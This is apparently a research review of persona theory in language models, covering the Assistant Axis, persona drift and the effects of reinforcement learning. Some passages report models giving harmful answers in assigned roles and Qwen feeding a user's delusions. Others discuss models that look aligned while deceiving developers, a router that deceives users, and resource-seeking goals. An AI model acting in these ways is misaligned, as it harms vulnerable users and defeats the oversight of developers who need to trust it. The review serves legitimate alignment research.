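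The measurements are too noisy to support Wang, Zhuang and Liu's conclusion that features of the text, such as how often commands appear, cause these traits. A model that chose answers from 1 to 5 at random would have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's results were similar, with averages between 3.07 and 3.33 and standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. With about 200 statements per trait, random error alone would move each average by about 0.09, as much as the 11 versions differed in agreeableness.

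Their published averages can also be compared with the theory of stability and plasticity in human personality. Across the 11 versions, extraversion and openness correlate positively (0.59), as the theory predicts. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at only 0.09. Neuroticism correlates positively with both agreeableness (0.35) and conscientiousness (0.16), where the theory predicts negative correlations. A correlation across 11 versions is typically off by about 0.3, so only the correlation between extraversion and openness is clearly different from zero, and a few more versions could change even that.

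## The trained Assistant: one character taken from the population

People who use a chat model usually talk to one character, the Assistant, and a developer who trains the model further usually wants to change that character. If earlier training has selected the Assistant, later changes may resemble changes in one person over their life more than differences between people, and Molenaar's objection would apply again. How much this matters depends on how firmly post-training fixes the Assistant and where the Assistant falls within the population of characters.

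### Mapping 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters inside three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help draw up 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the responses that expressed it. They looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

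The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions. Bards and ghosts are at one end, and consultants and reviewers at the other. The calculation of this direction didn't include the default Assistant, but the Assistant was only 0.03 from the consultants' end on a scale where the two most extreme roles score 0 and 1. It was fairly ordinary on the next nine directions, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The difference between the Assistant's average activations and those of the roles, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, points roughly the same way as the main direction.

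The roles near the Assistant are not fully independent of it. A model asked to be a lawyer often offers legal help while still calling itself a language model. The main direction may therefore measure both how the characters differ and how completely a prompt replaced the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base version of Gemma, before post-training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base model was processing responses written by the chat model, which already differed from role to role. Their steering test is more convincing. When they steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and described themselves as more agreeable. Gemma also became less neurotic, as the human stability factor implies, but Llama's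 other change was a fall in openness. Post-training seems to have started from helpful human characters that the model could already play, which supports selection, and then added the idea of being an AI.

### Forecasts near the edge

A correlation estimated across a whole population can mislead about characters near its edge. Part of the problem is range restriction, which makes a correlation weaker in a group that varies less. Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at r = 0.5 across all characters, and honesty varies only k = 0.3 times as much among those who resemble the Assistant. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation in that group is

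rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²) = 0.17

Range restriction weakens the correlation but leaves the slope at 0.5, so a given change in honesty would bring the same change in kindness as before.

A nonlinear relation is more serious, and one of Lu and colleagues' experiments suggests one. They gave a model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked it a harmful question in the second. Harmful answers became more common with distance from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But they were very rare near the Assistant, and far from it their frequency depended on the role. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

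Suppose that characters are spread evenly along a scale from 0, the Assistant's end, to 1. The rate of harmful answers is zero up to 0.5, then rises steadily to 40% at 1. A straight line fitted to all the characters predicts 4 percentage points more harm per 0.1 step. But moving a character from 0 to 0.1 adds nothing, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 8 points. A developer who tested only small changes to the Assistant could wrongly conclude that larger ones were safe.

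Training can also push the Assistant past every character in the sample, where there is no data to support the straight line. The Assistant is near the edge of the sample on only one of the ten leading directions, so forecasts for traits that lie mainly along the other nine should be more reliable.

### One character in many conversations

Once the character is fixed, its variation between conversations corresponds to within-person variation in humans. Lu and colleagues measured some of this variation by having other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. Coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three towards the other end of the axis.

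The latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. On this evidence, drift is mostly a reaction to the user's latest message rather than something that builds up by itself, although the user's messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

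Post-training doesn't firmly confine a model to the Assistant character. When prompts assigned the models harmful characters, 65 to 89% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when the models received the questions alone. A model can also return to the Assistant after playing another character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who arranged insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. The models can evidently still play other characters, so further training could still select among them.

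*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in coding sessions much longer than ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had found little drift in coding, but in these sessions some models drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Shortening the earlier context did not reliably reset them, but a single anchoring message largely restored the intended manner.

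*DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that personal details about a user in a model's memory changed its written reasoning on questions without a checkable answer by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Further training reduced this effect in small and medium-sized models but did not remove it.

People vary between contexts as well. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, built a dataset called Chameleon from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, with three posts per user, each from a different community. They had GPT-4o estimate 26 characteristics of the author from each post, including the Big Five, personal values and attitudes to risk. Between 72 and 74% of the variation in these estimates was between posts by the same user, and the rest came from stable differences between users.

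The within-user share includes measurement error, which may be large. The researchers prepared the posts for GPT-4o in two ways, one based on word lists and the other on a language model. The two sets of scores for the same characteristic correlated at only 0.06 on average. If half of the variance in the scores were error, stable differences would account for about 54% of the remainder. The study supports the claim that people write differently in different settings, but the size of the within-user share is uncertain.

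Harry and colleagues also gave three models the same questions with six descriptions of the user's psychology, and the replies hardly differed. That makes the Assistant look steadier than a person. But the conversations in Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is less steady when a user's distress unfolds over many turns than when a prompt describes it.

These studies measure one quantity at a time, such as distance from the Assistant or tone, and don't report how two traits vary together across one Assistant's conversations. Transcripts in *The Assistant Axis* hint that warmth can rise as truthfulness falls. As Qwen drifted, it promised a lonely user constant companionship and encouraged another user's delusions about AI while that user's family worried. If honesty and kindness go together across people, this pattern within one character is the reverse. But the researchers chose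 the conversations to show harmful drift, so the pattern may not be typical.

A proper measurement would score the Assistant's honesty and kindness in several hundred varied conversations and compare the slope relating the two traits with the slope across characters. Measurements of activations would also need a control for overlapping directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) estimates how far random features move a model along an Assistant axis because they overlap with it, and uses this as a baseline for the features of interest.

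The two slopes might be similar. Lu and colleagues found that the directions that separate characters accounted for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 of the Assistant's responses to prompts from a chat dataset. However, most of the Assistant's variation probably reflects the content and wording of each response.

### Whether reinforcement learning weakens the characters

Even if the Assistant began as one character chosen from the population, long reinforcement learning might turn it into something unlike any character in the training text. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* accepts that training on example answers mostly selects among existing characters, but argues that training on rewards does more than select.

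In a LessWrong exchange under *1a3orn's shortform*, Habryka argues that reinforcement learning will reduce the influence of personas. He thinks personas stay close to human text, which limits them to roughly human ability, so very capable systems will have to work in some other way. He also argues that a model whose bad traits all appear together can't be pursuing a bad goal very effectively, because the best way to pursue one is to look perfectly aligned. If he is right, findings such as those on D would be least useful for the most dangerous models, which could be polite, patient and apparently kind while deceiving their developers.

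As evidence, Habryka notes that the exact wording of a prompt used to matter a great deal and now matters much less. Another participant replies that the Assistant can gain knowledge no human has, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and still behave like a person in other ways. A third argues that a model learned most of its goal-directed behaviour by predicting people, so reinforcement learning will probably extend that ability instead of building a new one. Unlike Habryka, this participant takes the change in prompting as a sign that models now respond to requests more as a person would, as would happen if training strengthened the personas at the expense of everything else the model could predict.

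Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a small controlled test in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained copies of one model on school mathematics in several ways, then measured how much each copy's accuracy on harder problems depended on the character named in the prompt. Their stability score is the accuracy under the worst character divided by the accuracy under the best, so 1 means the character makes no difference. They separately measured how consistently the model stayed in a role.

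| Training | Average accuracy | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| Imitating reference answers | 34.6% | 0.81 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with varied characters in the prompts | 47.1% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning made the model slightly less sensitive to the character in the prompt and slightly worse at staying in a role. Imitation had a larger effect on both. We would expect the opposite if imitation only selected among characters and rewards destroyed them. Adding varied characters to the reinforcement learning prompts left the model better at role-play than it had been at the start. How much of the population survives training therefore depends partly on what the developer includes in it.

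The researchers also compared released models and found that Qwen3, which was trained with rewards for checkable answers, was more stable than Llama. Models were told to play a child in kindergarten, and an automatic judge decided which of two sounded more like one. It chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 50% of comparisons and the much larger Qwen3-32B in 33%. The two models differ in many other ways, though, and one childlike character is a narrow test. *ContextEcho* found that some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, and found the same range among other models, so reasoning training alone doesn't determine how firmly a model keeps its character. Neither study isolates the effect of the much longer reinforcement learning that frontier models receive.

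### Rewards act on answers

Oh and colleagues also give a theory of what rewards do to a mixture of characters, which they call styles. A style's new probability is proportional to

old probability × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

where μ is the chance that the style reaches the correct answer. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. This looks like Bayes' rule, with success in place of evidence.

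Under the same theory, however, training changes how each character behaves. Suppose a teacher and a joker each give half the answers, the teacher is right 80% of the time and the joker 20%, and e^(1/β) is 100. Training raises the teacher's share to 79%. It also raises the joker's own success rate from 20% to 96%, because correct answers become more probable whichever character gives them. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, but selection alone would raise it only to 68%, so most of the gain comes from changes within the characters.

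Side effects follow the same logic. The reward multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, w, and for any other trait Y,

change in mean Y = Cov(Y, w) ÷ mean of w

This is the total covariance, so it includes the covariance within characters, which dropped out under pure selection. If a character's blunt answers are correct more often than its gentle ones, rewarding correct answers will make that character blunter, even if competence and bluntness are unrelated across characters. A developer would need to know the correlations both within and across characters to predict the result. The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training may stop well short of it.

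### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues discuss whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict everything an AI system does. In one extreme view, which they call the operating system view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. In the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to pursue them. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without starting from human characters.

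The intermediate possibility, a router, is the most direct problem for forecasts from human data. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though Alice and Bob are both honest. Neither character has become less honest, so a correlation between honesty and kindness would predict no change in kindness, and a personality test of either character would miss the deception.

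The evidence about goals outside the Assistant is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as part of a computer notebook file, as a base model might. This suggests that the model can still predict ordinary documents after post-training, and the response showed no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own goals.

Another result is harder to explain by prediction alone. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the Assistant solved a probability problem (heads) or planned to poison a city's water (tails). When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the experiment, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The trained model may have acquired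 preferences of its own, or it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to other characters, including the user. If so, training the Assistant changes the population that any later training would select from.

The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a different limit. Some tendencies, such as seeking resources, might help with almost any goal, so enough optimization could produce them whichever persona the model started with. Correlations found in people would not predict tendencies that arise this way. A comment on the Center's essay suggests that training may have a milder effect, with the model settling on a small group of characters in the chat format it was trained on but still able to simulate the rest elsewhere.

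### Characters with no human example

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that it would fail for superintelligence. The training text contains no real superintelligent character, so reinforcement learning would have to extend the Assistant beyond any character in the text. A kind person who became far more intelligent might keep revising their values as they learned more. Bostock expects rewards for programming and mathematics to change a model by a different process, and so lead to different values.

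This is the most extreme case of the edge problem, because no correlation measured in people covers such a character. Commenters mostly accept this gap but dispute what follows from it. One points out that people have no superintelligent role models either, so the same doubt applies to plans for making humans more intelligent. Another expects the traits that training has strengthened to persist as a model improves, since passing some threshold wouldn't require a new character. On this view, if the model behaves badly later, the fault was probably already there and more power only revealed it.

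A third reply is to first train AI systems that can do safety research about as well as people, and leave the harder problem to them. The training text contains people of that ability, so correlations between people are more likely to apply. But a developer would still have to establish that these systems are honest before relying on their work.

Another reply comes from how the training works. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model has already produced, so the original character could have given each rewarded answer by chance. Picking the best of 1,024 answers, for example, provides only as much selection as 10 yes-or-no choices. This limits how far one round can move the model, but thousands of rounds may add up to behaviour that the original character would almost never have shown.

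### How alike the models are

If different models end up with much the same Assistant, comparing them reveals little about how traits go together. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. Groups of the 50 most similar answers included answers from about 8 different models on average. If every model answered distinctively, each group would come from only one model.

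Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity arises because the models are answering the same request. Two people who each write a metaphor about time will also produce more similar texts than two people writing about different things. Some similarity remained after the researchers allowed for this, and they leave open whether the models have converged. They also found that prompting reliably increased the variety of answers, so the default answers understate how varied the models' output can be.

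Lu and colleagues mapped three models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, whose main directions almost match. On the third direction, however, the roles' positions correlate at only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third direction is nearly unrelated to either of theirs. Gemma's Assistant is closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. A developer might be able to reuse another model's correlations for traits that lie along the main direction, but would have to measure the correlations for other traits in their own model.
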